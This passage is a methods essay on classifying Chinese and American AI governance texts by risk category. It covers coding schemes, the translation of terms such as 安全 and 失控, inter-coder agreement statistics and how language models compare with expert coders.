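Siddiqui and colleagues made two main changes to AGORA's scheme. They labelled short spans of text instead of whole documents, and they added two categories. The first, "dangerous capabilities", covers abilities that could pose large-scale threats to national security: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication. Its addition suggests that AGORA's list of faults did not cover these risks well. The second, on the governance side, covers the use of AI to improve safety.

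Researchers went through each document line by line and flagged uncertain cases for the team, and an editor checked samples. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries overlapped on each risk and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They did not calculate a formal measure of agreement. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material showed the two countries understanding a risk in the same way. "Moderate" meant some shared understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

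| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency for users; poor reliability |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

These grades compare how each side understands a risk, not how worried it is. Two countries that each mentioned reliability once, in similar words, could score "strong", while two that were both alarmed about AI-made weapons but described the problem differently would score only "moderate".

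The grades also don't compare one government with another. Of the 241 quotations the researchers extracted from Chinese documents, 115 came from companies and 82, about a third, came from Party and state bodies. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese evidence the paper cites for robustness is a white paper by Alibaba and another from industry. The two "strong" grades draw more on official sources. Transparency is supported by TC260 and the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, and reliability by the industry ministry.

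The "dangerous capabilities" category matters most for the two risks that trackers usually ask about, misuse and loss of control, but it combines them under a single grade of "moderate", which doesn't describe either very well. Siddiqui and colleagues found "quite strong" overlap on CBRN weapons, although Chinese texts mentioned them less often. They found some common ground on cyberattacks and little Chinese concern about persuasion. They also found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about autonomy, self-replication and escape from human oversight, but much wider discussion of these risks in the United States. Weapons and cyberattacks mostly involve misuse, while self-replication and escape involve loss of control.

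### Building the categories from the rules

Another approach is to derive the categories from existing policies. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) used eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The researchers read every line, listed each risk named in the policies, merged the ones that matched and grouped the results. They worked by hand, without language models, to avoid invented or inaccurate entries. The taxonomy sorts 314 specific risks into 45 groups, which are combined into 16 broader groups and then into four top-level categories: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks.

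This method keeps risks that a foreign list might leave out. The clearest Chinese examples are political. Some company policies in the study tell users not to engage in "subverting state power", "damaging state interests" or "undermining national unity", and the researchers describe Chinese regulators' efforts to enforce such limits as censorship. A scheme limited to frontier risks would exclude these. AIR 2024 treats them like any other risk, so a text can match many of its categories without discussing catastrophic dangers.

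Chinese and American texts may also treat the same risk category differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT's safety tests put hazardous chemicals under "content security", near gambling and pornography. In effect, the tests check whether the model produced something forbidden. Biden's order addressed how much an AI system would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find online. Both count as mentions of chemical risk, but a model that repeated a textbook warning about a toxic chemical might fail a content test while barely helping anyone build a weapon.

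*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) looks for such differences without preset risk categories, by mapping which words occur together in AI governance texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, 安全 is linked to more words than any other term is. The words most closely associated with it include stability, testing, rights and interests, and the filing of documents with regulators. The core of the Chinese network is generated content and its labelling, while the EU's is conformity assessment (checking that a product meets the rules) and the American core includes education, employment and finance. Neither misuse nor loss of control is among the leading Chinese terms. A map of common words isn't designed to pick up rare ones, which can matter a great deal if Xi uses them.

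Counting how many AIR 2024 categories a company covers can also mislead. Among the nine companies, the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered the most. It was also the only one offering services in the EU, the United States and China, so it had three sets of rules to reflect. The researchers say that more coverage is not necessarily better and doesn't measure how much a company does about safety. The same caution applies to governments, because a state that bans many kinds of content will cover many categories.

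AIR 2024 is now partly out of date. It treats Biden's order as current American policy and predates the first version of TC260's Framework, which came out later that year. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) used AIR 2024's categories as the basis for a model safety benchmark. Siddiqui and colleagues also built on AIR 2024's approach of reading government and company documents together.

### The classes that Chinese drafters use

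TC260 sorts risks by where they arise. The first version of its Framework has two classes. "Inherent" risks come from the technology's models and algorithms, its data, and the systems it runs on. "Application" risks come from how the technology is used, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Each class has 13 entries.

The Framework classes both kinds of risk that foreign trackers look for, misuse and loss of control, as application risks. It lists cyberattacks under cyberspace risks, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under real-world risks. AI that replicates itself, acquires outside resources and tries to take control from humans is listed under ethical risks, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order. A foreign reader might expect an AI's attempt to seize power to count as an inherent risk, since it comes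 from the system's behaviour. The inherent class also includes some deliberate attacks, such as poisoning training data or stealing a model's parameters, because they exploit weaknesses in the technology.

The English text of the Framework also uses the phrase "loss of control" in the entry on economic and social security, which covers fields such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. There it means a system failing because of improper use or an outside attack. A search for that phrase would find this entry but might miss the later one about AI seizing control, which uses the word "uncontrollable".

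The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025 (Lin 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). It added principles for grading risks and a third class, "derivative" risks, for the wider effects of AI applications on society (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives examples ranging from lost jobs and electricity use to AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. It attributes the three classes to version 1.0, but the text of that version has only two.

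Changes to the Framework's categories can mislead anyone who counts its risks by category over time. If TC260 classed AI escaping human control as an application risk in 2024 and a derivative risk in 2025, the counts would show one warning disappearing and a new one appearing, when TC260 had moved the same warning between categories.

Version 2.0 also uses the language of control to describe misuse. China Daily reports that it warns of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to make them. In this scenario, people lose control of the knowledge, though the AI may be working as intended. Coders would classify the warning as loss of control if they went by its wording, but as misuse if they went by the cause of the risk.

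Foreign analysts often sort the risks in the TC260 document into their own categories. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) highlights two growing concerns, abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, but neither is the name of a TC260 class. This kind of summary helps foreign readers, as long as they don't mistake the headings for the committee's own categories.

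The Chinese division also appears outside TC260. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates risks inherent to language models from those that arise in applications, then rates them as high, medium or low. A Chinese official who speaks of "inherent" risks is therefore using an established term, and a tracker that has no label for it will lose some of what the official meant.

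### Coding Xi Jinping's speech

The choice of scheme matters a lot when classifying Xi's address to the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, because its passages on risk are so short. The official bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), makes four main points, the second of which is about safety. There Xi calls for attention to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use" (防范滥用恶用) and keep AI under human control. Near the end of the speech, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve measures to prevent "loss of control" (防范失控).

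The split used abroad is between misuse and loss of control. "Abuses and malicious use" and "loss of control" seem easy to classify under it. Only the demand that AI stay under human control is hard to classify, because it shares a sentence with the words on misuse. It could be a second warning about loss of control, or a general principle that covers both risks.

AGORA leaves out speeches like this one. If its editors did code it, the tags would describe Xi's remedies more fully than the risks he raises. The call for laws and response systems fits a governance strategy, and "monitor" is one of the codebook's keywords for evaluation. "Abuses and malicious use" doesn't specify a fault in an AI system or a particular harm. "Loss of control" might get a tag for reliability if the editor took it to mean a system that fails to work as required.

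Siddiqui and colleagues would probably have left the speech out too, because Xi gave it at an international event and they wanted texts for domestic audiences. If they had included it, "loss of control" would naturally fall under "dangerous capabilities", which covers autonomy and self-replication. A generous coder would also give that label to "abuses and malicious use", so the labels would not distinguish the two phrases. A strict coder would leave "abuses and malicious use" unlabelled because Xi doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or any other capability.

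The government documents in AIR 2024 all contain some binding restrictions, so Xi's speech wouldn't qualify. If it did, the nearest category for "loss of control" would be "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which is part of a larger group called "Operational Misuses". At that level, Xi's warning about AI escaping control would count as a warning about misuse.

TC260's classes fit Xi's wording best, at least in Chinese. The official translation of his phrase says "secondary" where English versions of the Framework say "derivative", but both words translate 衍生, so Xi names two of the three classes. In commentary published by DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati reads "inherent" as a possible sign of concern about flaws in model design. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also published there, stresses how prominently Xi placed the phrase, since leaders used to leave safety to the end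 or mention it briefly with other topics. Neither reading depends on the words "loss of control", which get most of the attention abroad.

| Scheme | Would it include the speech? | "Abuses and malicious use" | "Loss of control" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split used abroad | Yes | Misuse | Loss of control |
| AGORA | No | No clear risk factor | Perhaps reliability |
| Adapted AGORA (US-China comparison) | Probably not | Dangerous capabilities, or no label | Dangerous capabilities, or poor reliability |
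| AIR 2024 | No | A general mention of misuse | Autonomous unsafe operation, within "Operational Misuses" |
| Framework 1.0 classes | Not designed to select texts | Application | Application (ethical) |
| Framework 2.0 classes | Not designed to select texts | Application | Derivative |

The last column assumes that Xi meant AI escaping human direction. If he meant a system that breaks down or is compromised by an attacker, "loss of control" would be an application risk in the real-world group under version 1.0.

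### Choices that change the totals

If each passage can have only one label, the coder must decide whether Xi's sentence about malicious use and human control is mainly about one or the other. Allowing several labels avoids that choice, but there can then be more labels than passages. Siddiqui and colleagues made a separate entry for each category a passage addressed, so their 430 quotations may include the same words more than once.

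Misuse and loss of control can occur together, so it is usually better to allow a statement more than one label. A criminal might release an agent that copies itself from server to server until nobody, including the criminal, can stop it. A coder could record separately whether a person intended harm (here, yes) and whether people could still stop the system (here, no), without having to choose a single category.

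Counting documents can give a different result from counting the entries within them. Framework 1.0 warns about both misuse and loss of control, so a count by document gives each risk one mark. Of its 26 entries, however, at least four describe deliberate misuse (cyberattacks, crime, weapons, and what TC260 calls cognitive warfare), while only one describes AI taking control from humans. A researcher could use the first count to argue that TC260 treats the two risks alike, and the second to argue that it worries about misuse four times as much.

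A count of sentences would depend on the language of the text, because Xi's words on inherent risks, malicious use and human control form one sentence in Chinese but two in the official English version. Counting paragraphs avoids this problem, but a paragraph can mix subjects. The same paragraph of Xi's speech ends by opposing "overstretching the national security concept", which is a complaint about other countries' policies rather than a warning about AI.

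The results depend just as much on how broadly the coder defines each risk. Xi uses 失控 ("loss of control") once and refers to misuse once, so a narrow definition gives one reference to each. But Xi also calls twice for AI to be "controllable" and once for it to remain under human control. Counting all of these gives four references to control and one to misuse. The broad count is hard to defend because "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy, but it would be allowed under a codebook whose only criterion is "mentions control".

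Some schemes try to separate a mention of a risk from real emphasis. AIR 2024 gives half credit to a risk that a policy names without elaborating. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to score about 1,000 AGORA documents from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. The top score, "good coverage", requires clear and specific references with at least several sentences of description, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). The Initiative found that documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, lack of capability or robustness, privacy and transparency. It cautions that the model tended to give too much credit to governance language, and that the collection is mostly American, so the ranking shows little about China.

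Under a rule based on length, Xi's speech could not reach the top score because it has only one clause on loss of control, even though he is the most senior speaker in the system. Framework 1.0's entry on uncontrollable AI could not reach the top score on its own either, because it is very specific but only one sentence long. Long technical standards would score well. Length is a reasonable guide to emphasis among documents of the same type, but a poor way to compare a leader's speech with a standard.

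Countermeasures can be a better guide than categories to how developed the response to a risk is. For weapons, Framework 1.0 tells developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets, and asks for better tracing of how customers use AI systems. For ethical risks, the category that includes uncontrollable AI, it lists only two technical measures: filtering against discrimination, and emergency controls for systems in key sectors. Neither deals specifically with self-replication or attempts to seize control. Judged by these countermeasures, TC260 had a more developed response to weapons misuse than to loss of control in 2024, although it listed both risks.

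Risks that a document doesn't mention are the hardest to code. AIR 2024 marks a missing risk with an empty circle and MIT gives it a 1, but the omission can have several causes. The risk may be outside the document's scope, as bioweapons are for a standard on labelling AI-generated images. Officials may have addressed it in a document that nobody has collected. Or the drafters may have considered a warning and removed it, which would be the most revealing case.

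An example of this last kind is the weapons warning that TC260 published in February 2024 and then left out of its draft standard. Siddiqui and colleagues note the removal but still count the warning as evidence that China shares the concern. A table built only from the later draft would show a blank for weapons, just as it would for a standard that had no reason to mention them. To distinguish the two cases, a coder has to record whether the subject was within the document's scope and whether an earlier draft had covered it.

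## How does translation change what gets counted?

A coder who works from an English version relies on the translator's decisions about what the Chinese means. For three common terms, 安全, 失控 and 通用人工智能, those decisions can change a statement's category or remove it from the count.

### 安全: safety or security

In its preface, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) finds that 人工智能安全 involves more complex risks than 传统网络安全 and 数据安全. English has settled names for the last two, "traditional cybersecurity" and "data security", but the first could be "AI safety" or "AI security". If the translator picks "AI security", the sentence seems to be about a new branch of computer security, and someone collecting warnings about advanced AI may well skip it, though they would include the same sentence if it said "AI safety".

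In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) explains that 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", covers extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. He translates it as "safety/security" unless the context makes one meaning clear. He notes that senior leaders repeated for years that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. The CAC's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations", but these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed people's rights. Counting every such use of 安全 as AI safety would therefore show years of official concern about extreme risks that, in Sheehan's view, were still marginal in Chinese policy.

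The purpose of a measure is therefore one clue to the meaning. Sheehan used two others to interpret the Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight in July 2024. He told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the call appears in a section on public security and public safety, and that the decision and later explanatory documents tend to group AI with large-scale industrial safety or use terms that once referred to industrial accidents. These clues make "safety" the better translation. But industrial accidents don't necessarily involve a loss of human control, so the passage is good evidence of concern about serious accidents but weaker evidence of concern about loss of control.

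The newer sense of "AI safety" hasn't replaced the older ones. In 2024 Sheehan thought deepfakes fell outside the sense that policy documents had begun to use. But according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a special issue of Concordia's newsletter, the only specific AI risks listed in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

Experienced analysts can also disagree about a single text. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the 人工智能安全承诺, a pledge whose English version refers to "AI safety and security". China Media Project reports that Scott Singer of Carnegie saw a strong similarity to international thinking about catastrophic risks, but it disagrees with him. It points out that ten of the signatories contributed to the CAC's 2025 standards for generative AI. Those standards list 31 主要安全风险 ("main safety and security risks"), with violations of "core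 socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. This shows that those ten companies knew the political meaning of 安全, but they may also have had catastrophic risks in mind. A coder would do better to label the individual promises in the pledge than to rely on its title.

The titles of standards also don't settle whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses both words in its translation of the title of the national standard on generative AI, State Administration for Market Regulation and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). 安全 is "security" in that part of the title and "safety" in the rest, "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". The standard grew out of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial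 Intelligence Services* (2024). Much of that earlier document concerns banned content, but it also contains warnings about frontier risks, so a single label for all of it would hide either the censorship or the warnings.

A translator's choice between "safety" and "security" can also make the same Chinese official sound more like a partner or more like a rival. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that in American policy "safety" implies a shared vulnerability, while "security" implies a competitive advantage.

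### 失控: what has gone out of control?

Chinese literature has no established definition of 失控 for AI, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual paper that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) posted in January 2026. Its author is Li Qiang, a law professor who shares a name with the premier. Li proposes defining the term as a situation in which an AI system fails to operate according to the goals humans intended, or humans can't effectively supervise it and intervene.

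Li also collects existing uses of the term and related phrases, mostly from TC260's Framework 2.0. These uses describe very different events, and the English wording doesn't consistently match the Chinese.

| Chinese phrase | English in the glossary | What happens | Contains 失控? | Contains "loss of control"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 脱离人类控制 (Framework 2.0) | "loss of human control" | AI gains resources, copies itself and competes with people for control | No | No |
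| 核生化导武器知识、能力失控 (Framework 2.0) | "Loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of weapons | Extremists use AI to learn how to make weapons | Yes | Yes |
| 失控风险 (Framework 2.0) | "uncontrolled risks" | AI threatens human survival | Yes | No |
| 行为失控 (a 2025 white paper on AI agents) | "Behavioral loss of control" | An agent leaves its intended path, for example because its objective doesn't match what people wanted | Yes | Yes |

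As with version 1.0, a search for the usual term in either language would miss the entry about AI competing with humans for control. Sheehan and Singer avoid this problem by sorting entries by what happens in them, so they treat the weapons entry as misuse.

Sorting by heading also causes problems, because a coder could count both arms control and content filtering as responses to AI escaping human control. Under a heading about a joint response to 失控 risks, TC260 calls for tighter controls on the end use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings, to prevent misuse. Li's list of measures against 失控 includes 安全护栏 ("safety guardrails"), which filter a model's inputs and outputs, partly to keep generated content compliant.

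In a July 2026 speech, Xi used the phrase 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control") without explaining it. Framework 2.0 can help interpret the phrase, which also appears in the name of one of its principles. There, TC260 explains that AI must always remain under human control and must not threaten humanity's survival. If Xi's speechwriters were following the Framework, he probably meant AI escaping human control. But one shared phrase is fairly weak evidence that they were, and they may have chosen it independently.

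### 通用人工智能: artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets Chinese policy for 2026 to 2030, mentions 通用人工智能 once, in the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". In a 2026 DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute also took the term to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the writer Johanna Costigan translated it as "general-purpose" AI. "General-purpose" describes what a system can be used for, while American definitions of AGI usually compare it with human intelligence.

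A coder who accepts Triolo's reading would label the phrase as a statement about very advanced AI, and might cite it in the dispute over whether China is racing to build AGI. The phrase could be ordinary industrial policy if Costigan's reading is right.

Chinese usage gives Costigan some support. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, 苏 and 贾 (2025) write of "通用人工智能 technology, represented by large language models" (以大语言模型为代表的通用人工智能技术), which is technology that already exists. A search for AGI warnings that starts from this term, as Wasil and Durgin's did, can therefore turn up texts about today's chatbots.

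Judging by the plan's wording, though, its drafters probably meant something more general than today's models. Officials wouldn't normally need to "explore development paths" for a product that is already on sale. Concordia's newsletter reports that the plan separately calls for "general-purpose large models", so the drafters had another way to refer to current systems. But the phrase doesn't specify that the AI must match or exceed human abilities, so a careful coder would record "more general AI, level not specified".

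Claims about when the term first appeared also depend on the translation. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Concordia is more cautious, calling it the first in such a document since a Politburo study session in 2023 and warning that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily have the connotations of "AGI". In the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a commenter objected that Chinese AI plans had used the term since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was the better translation. If the commenter is right about 2017, a tracker who counts the Chinese term would find nothing new in the plan, but one who counts references to AGI might report a policy change.

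Concordia counted 30 mentions of AI in the plan, while Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing for DigiChina, counted 52. Neither explains the method, but translation could account for part of the gap. The plan's sentence on new technologies contains 人工智能, the full Chinese term for artificial intelligence, only once, as part of 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"). Xinhua's English version of the sentence mentions AI four times, in "artificial general intelligence", "multi-modal AI", "AI agent" and "embodied AI". The last three include "AI" because it sounds natural in English where the Chinese has only 智能 ("intelligence") or no such word.

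### Official English and machine translation

Official English versions are convenient and show how a Chinese body wants foreigners to understand it, but they aren't always close to the original. CSET translated the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), the basis for the Five-Year Plan, even though Xinhua had already published an English version. CSET's translation manager thought Xinhua's text glossed over much of the nuance. Xinhua also calls the document "Recommendations" rather than "Proposal".

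CSET's version puts many of the Chinese terms in brackets and explains translation choices that depend on context. For example, a note says that 大国 (literally "big country") becomes "great power" in passages on geopolitics but only "power" in phrases such as "science and technology power". This lets readers who disagree with a translation see where the choice was made. CSET still made a mistake in its introduction, which says the Central Committee approved the document at its Fifth Plenum, while the text says the Fourth.

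TC260 published Framework 2.0 in both languages, with the English at the back of the same file, according to SESEC, so the two versions are easy to compare. In the weapons entry, the Chinese text is a warning about what could happen if people fail to manage the knowledge effectively (如不能有效管控). The English version quoted by Tsinghua CISS has "Without insufficient management", which taken literally means the opposite. A human reader would probably guess the intended meaning, but the English alone is a poor basis for coding.

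News coverage adds more English versions of the framework's wording. China Daily (2025) writes of "AI security risks" in an article on Framework 2.0, although the official English title uses "Safety". CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework*, which still has the words "ChatGPT said:" at the top of the page, also calls the document a "Framework for Security Governance of Artificial Intelligence". A tracker who identified documents by their English titles could record one framework three times, twice under security and once under safety.

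Using a language model isn't a mistake in itself. Sinocism's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* was also produced by an AI system, but it prints the Chinese beside the English, so readers can check any phrase they want to cite. Better models won't remove the ambiguity of 安全 ("safety" or "security") or 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI"), because it is in the Chinese. A fluent translation may even hide the ambiguity by using one English term with no sign of the other.

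### Glossaries for both sides

Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua CISS have held unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The participants found they needed to know what the other side meant by its terms, so each team began writing its own glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American definitions. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its glossary that March and one more on 20 January 2026, the day Tsinghua CISS posted its paper on 失控.

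The two definitions of loss of control overlap but aren't the same. For Brookings, it means that humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives people or copies itself. Li's definition also covers a system that merely fails to do what people intended. If a software fault made a delivery robot drive in circles until a worker switched it off, that would count as 失控 under the first half of Li's definition, but probably not as loss of control under Brookings's, because the worker could still stop the robot. A terrorist who gets weapons advice from an obedient chatbot doesn't fit either definition well, although Li lists that case.

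Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding when a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as to fund, train, equip or support it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the specific acts. The second test would be very strict if coders applied it to AI, because an agent that chose its own steps towards a goal could fail it even while its owner watched the agent and could shut it down.

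Neither glossary is official, and the American one has no entry for AI safety or AGI. China Focus points out that no mechanism feeds its definitions into the work of the American standards agency, NIST. The glossaries are useful for training coders because they show where experts from the two countries differ. They can't establish what a minister meant by 失控 in a particular speech, since the minister may never have seen them.

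### Rules for a coder

A few habits would prevent most of these errors:

1. **Assign labels from the Chinese.** English versions are useful for finding texts. If a statement exists only in English, record that.
2. **Copy the original term** with its whole sentence and the heading above it. Note who made any translation, and whether it was official, independent or by machine.
3. **Give each document one identity**, based on its Chinese title and issuer, and attach all the English titles to it.
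4. **Search for several phrases.** For AI escaping human control, these should include 脱离人类控制 and 争夺控制权 ("compete for control") as well as 失控.
5. **Label the event.** If a passage doesn't say what goes wrong, mark it "unclear".
6. **Publish totals with and without the unclear cases.** Suppose that 40 documents mention 人工智能安全. If 18 clearly discuss dangerous AI systems, 10 are about censorship or data protection and 12 are unclear, the honest result is "between 18 and 30". A keyword search would have reported 40.

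## How reliable is the coding, and can language models do it?

Coders who read the statements in Chinese and follow written rules will still disagree on some labels. To find out how often, researchers have two or more people code the same texts independently and compare their labels. They can compare a language model's labels with an expert's in the same way.

### Why 85% agreement can be mediocre

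Suppose two coders read the same 100 official statements and decide whether each one warns about loss of control.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Coder A: no | 7 | 75 | 82 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 85 statements out of 100, which sounds good. But 75 of those are statements in which neither coder found a warning, and two people who were guessing would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa, probably the most popular measure of agreement, corrects for this:

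kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coder A says yes 18% of the time and coder B 17%. If their answers were independent, both would say yes to about 3% of statements (0.18 × 0.17) and no to about 68% (0.82 × 0.83). Chance agreement is therefore about 71%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call 0.48 "moderate".

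At least one coder found a warning in 25 statements, but both did in only 10. A tracker could therefore publish a total of 10 if it required both coders to agree, 17 or 18 if it used one coder's labels, or 25 if it accepted either's. A third coder who marked every statement "no" without reading it would agree with coder A 82% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the coding of a rare theme is, and explicit warnings about loss of control are rare in most collections of official texts.

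One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common the theme is. If the same two coders had split their 85 agreements almost evenly between yes and no, kappa would have been about 0.70. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a more extreme case, in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when they gave nearly all the eyes the same rating, but 0.77 in a version of the data with balanced ratings. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values across studies.

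Some researchers use Gwet's AC1 instead, which estimates chance agreement differently. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* found that AC1 stayed close to the raw percentage whether a trait was rare or common. AC1 would be about 0.79 for the 100 statements above. The same coding could therefore score 0.85, 0.79 or 0.48, so readers need to know which measure a tracker chose. Publishing the four counts in the table would let anyone calculate all three.

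### Which trackers report agreement

None of the organisations that track Chinese statements on AI safety appears to publish a measure of how closely its coders agree. Concordia AI and MIRI don't, and Siddiqui and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion instead of measuring them. Discussion probably improves the final labels, but readers can't tell how hard the decisions were, such as whether the team's two graders readily agreed on the "moderate" rating for overlap on dangerous capabilities.

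Arnold and colleagues do report a figure for AGORA, an AC1 of 0.83 in an early test on 21 documents, with individual tags ranging from 0.43 to 1. This is respectable, but AC1 makes agreement in AGORA look high because most tags don't apply to most documents. Two people who each picked eight of the 77 tags at random would still agree on whether to apply about 81% of the 77. The scores for individual tags are more useful than the average for counting a single risk.

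### A tested scheme for Chinese directives

The most thorough test of coding on Chinese official texts comes from outside AI policy. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, presents the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication corpus, which contains 337,038 laws, regulations and ministry rules issued by the central government between October 1949 and March 2023. The team divided the documents into about 3.3 million paragraphs and labelled about 2.6 million of them by how firmly they instruct officials. They had described an earlier version of the corpus in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (2025).

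The labels come from a theory by Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist and co-author of the paper. Ang argues that Chinese leaders steer local officials by mixing clear orders with deliberately vague ones. The scheme has five colours. The examples here are invented.

| Colour | Message to officials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | You must not | "Agencies must not buy AI systems that have failed a safety test." |
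| Black | You can | "Establish a national database of AI incidents." |
| Yellow | You must | "Finish all inspections by June. Results will count in performance reviews." |
| Charcoal | Do it flexibly | "Run pilot schemes for testing AI agents, suited to local conditions." |
| Grey | You may or may not | "Where conditions permit, explore the testing of AI agents." |

Coders first decide whether a paragraph tells officials to do something, forbids them to do something or contains no directive. If it tells them to do something, the coders then choose between black, yellow, charcoal and grey. When a paragraph mixes signals, they colour each sentence and give the paragraph the most common colour. They may mark a paragraph "unsure" only as a last resort.

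Under the codebook, coders should not rely on keywords. "Must" suggests yellow, for example, but not in a sentence saying that applicants must meet certain conditions. Coders also judge whether the purpose is clear, which is different from whether the text is detailed. An order can have an obvious aim but leave the method open, or contain pages of detail without a clear aim.

Three coders who knew Chinese policymaking trained for three months, labelling about 500 paragraphs a week and then discussing the results. They did not confer during the rounds used to measure agreement. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of the measure for more than two coders, rose from 0.67 to 0.86. Given the chance agreement Sun and colleagues report, that means raw agreement rose from roughly 82% to 93%. Even specialists with a codebook initially disagreed on nearly a fifth of paragraphs, which is a warning for trackers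 that rely on one person's judgement.

### How models scored against the experts

The coders then labelled 6,000 paragraphs, which the team used to train and test language models. The table shows how well several models matched the experts on the first step.

| Model | Preparation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instructions only | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-235B | Instructions only | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instructions only | 0.62 |
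| GPT-4o-mini | Instructions and three examples | 0.69 |
| BERT-base-Chinese | Training on expert labels | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Training on expert labels | 0.84 |

Training made far more difference than the choice of model. After training, BERT-base-Chinese, a small and freely available model, did much better than larger models that had only instructions. Current models would probably do better from instructions alone than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, but a tracker would have to test that.

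On the second step, the trained GPT-4o-mini chose the right colour for 87.5% of paragraphs, with a kappa of 0.83. That test used 100 paragraphs of each colour, so the score might differ when the colours appear in their natural proportions. About 40% of the errors were confusions between charcoal and grey. This is a problem for research on technology policy, because Sun and colleagues found that flexible instructions dominate in digital and science policy. Their finding also means that a loosely worded instruction on AI safety may simply reflect the usual style of technology policy, so it is weak evidence that officials don't care.

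The first step shows how a model can overcount a rare category. Only about 6% of the test paragraphs were prohibitions, and the trained model found nearly all of them. But the reported errors imply that only about half of the paragraphs it labelled as prohibitions were correct. Many of the rest gave the state power to punish somebody else, such as by fining them for damaging banknotes. A reader who saw only the model's overall accuracy of 91% would not know that it counted about twice as many prohibitions as there were. A model used to find mentions of loss of control in official texts could make the same kind of error, for instance by counting every promise of "controllable" technology.

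### What the corpus offers a tracker of AI safety

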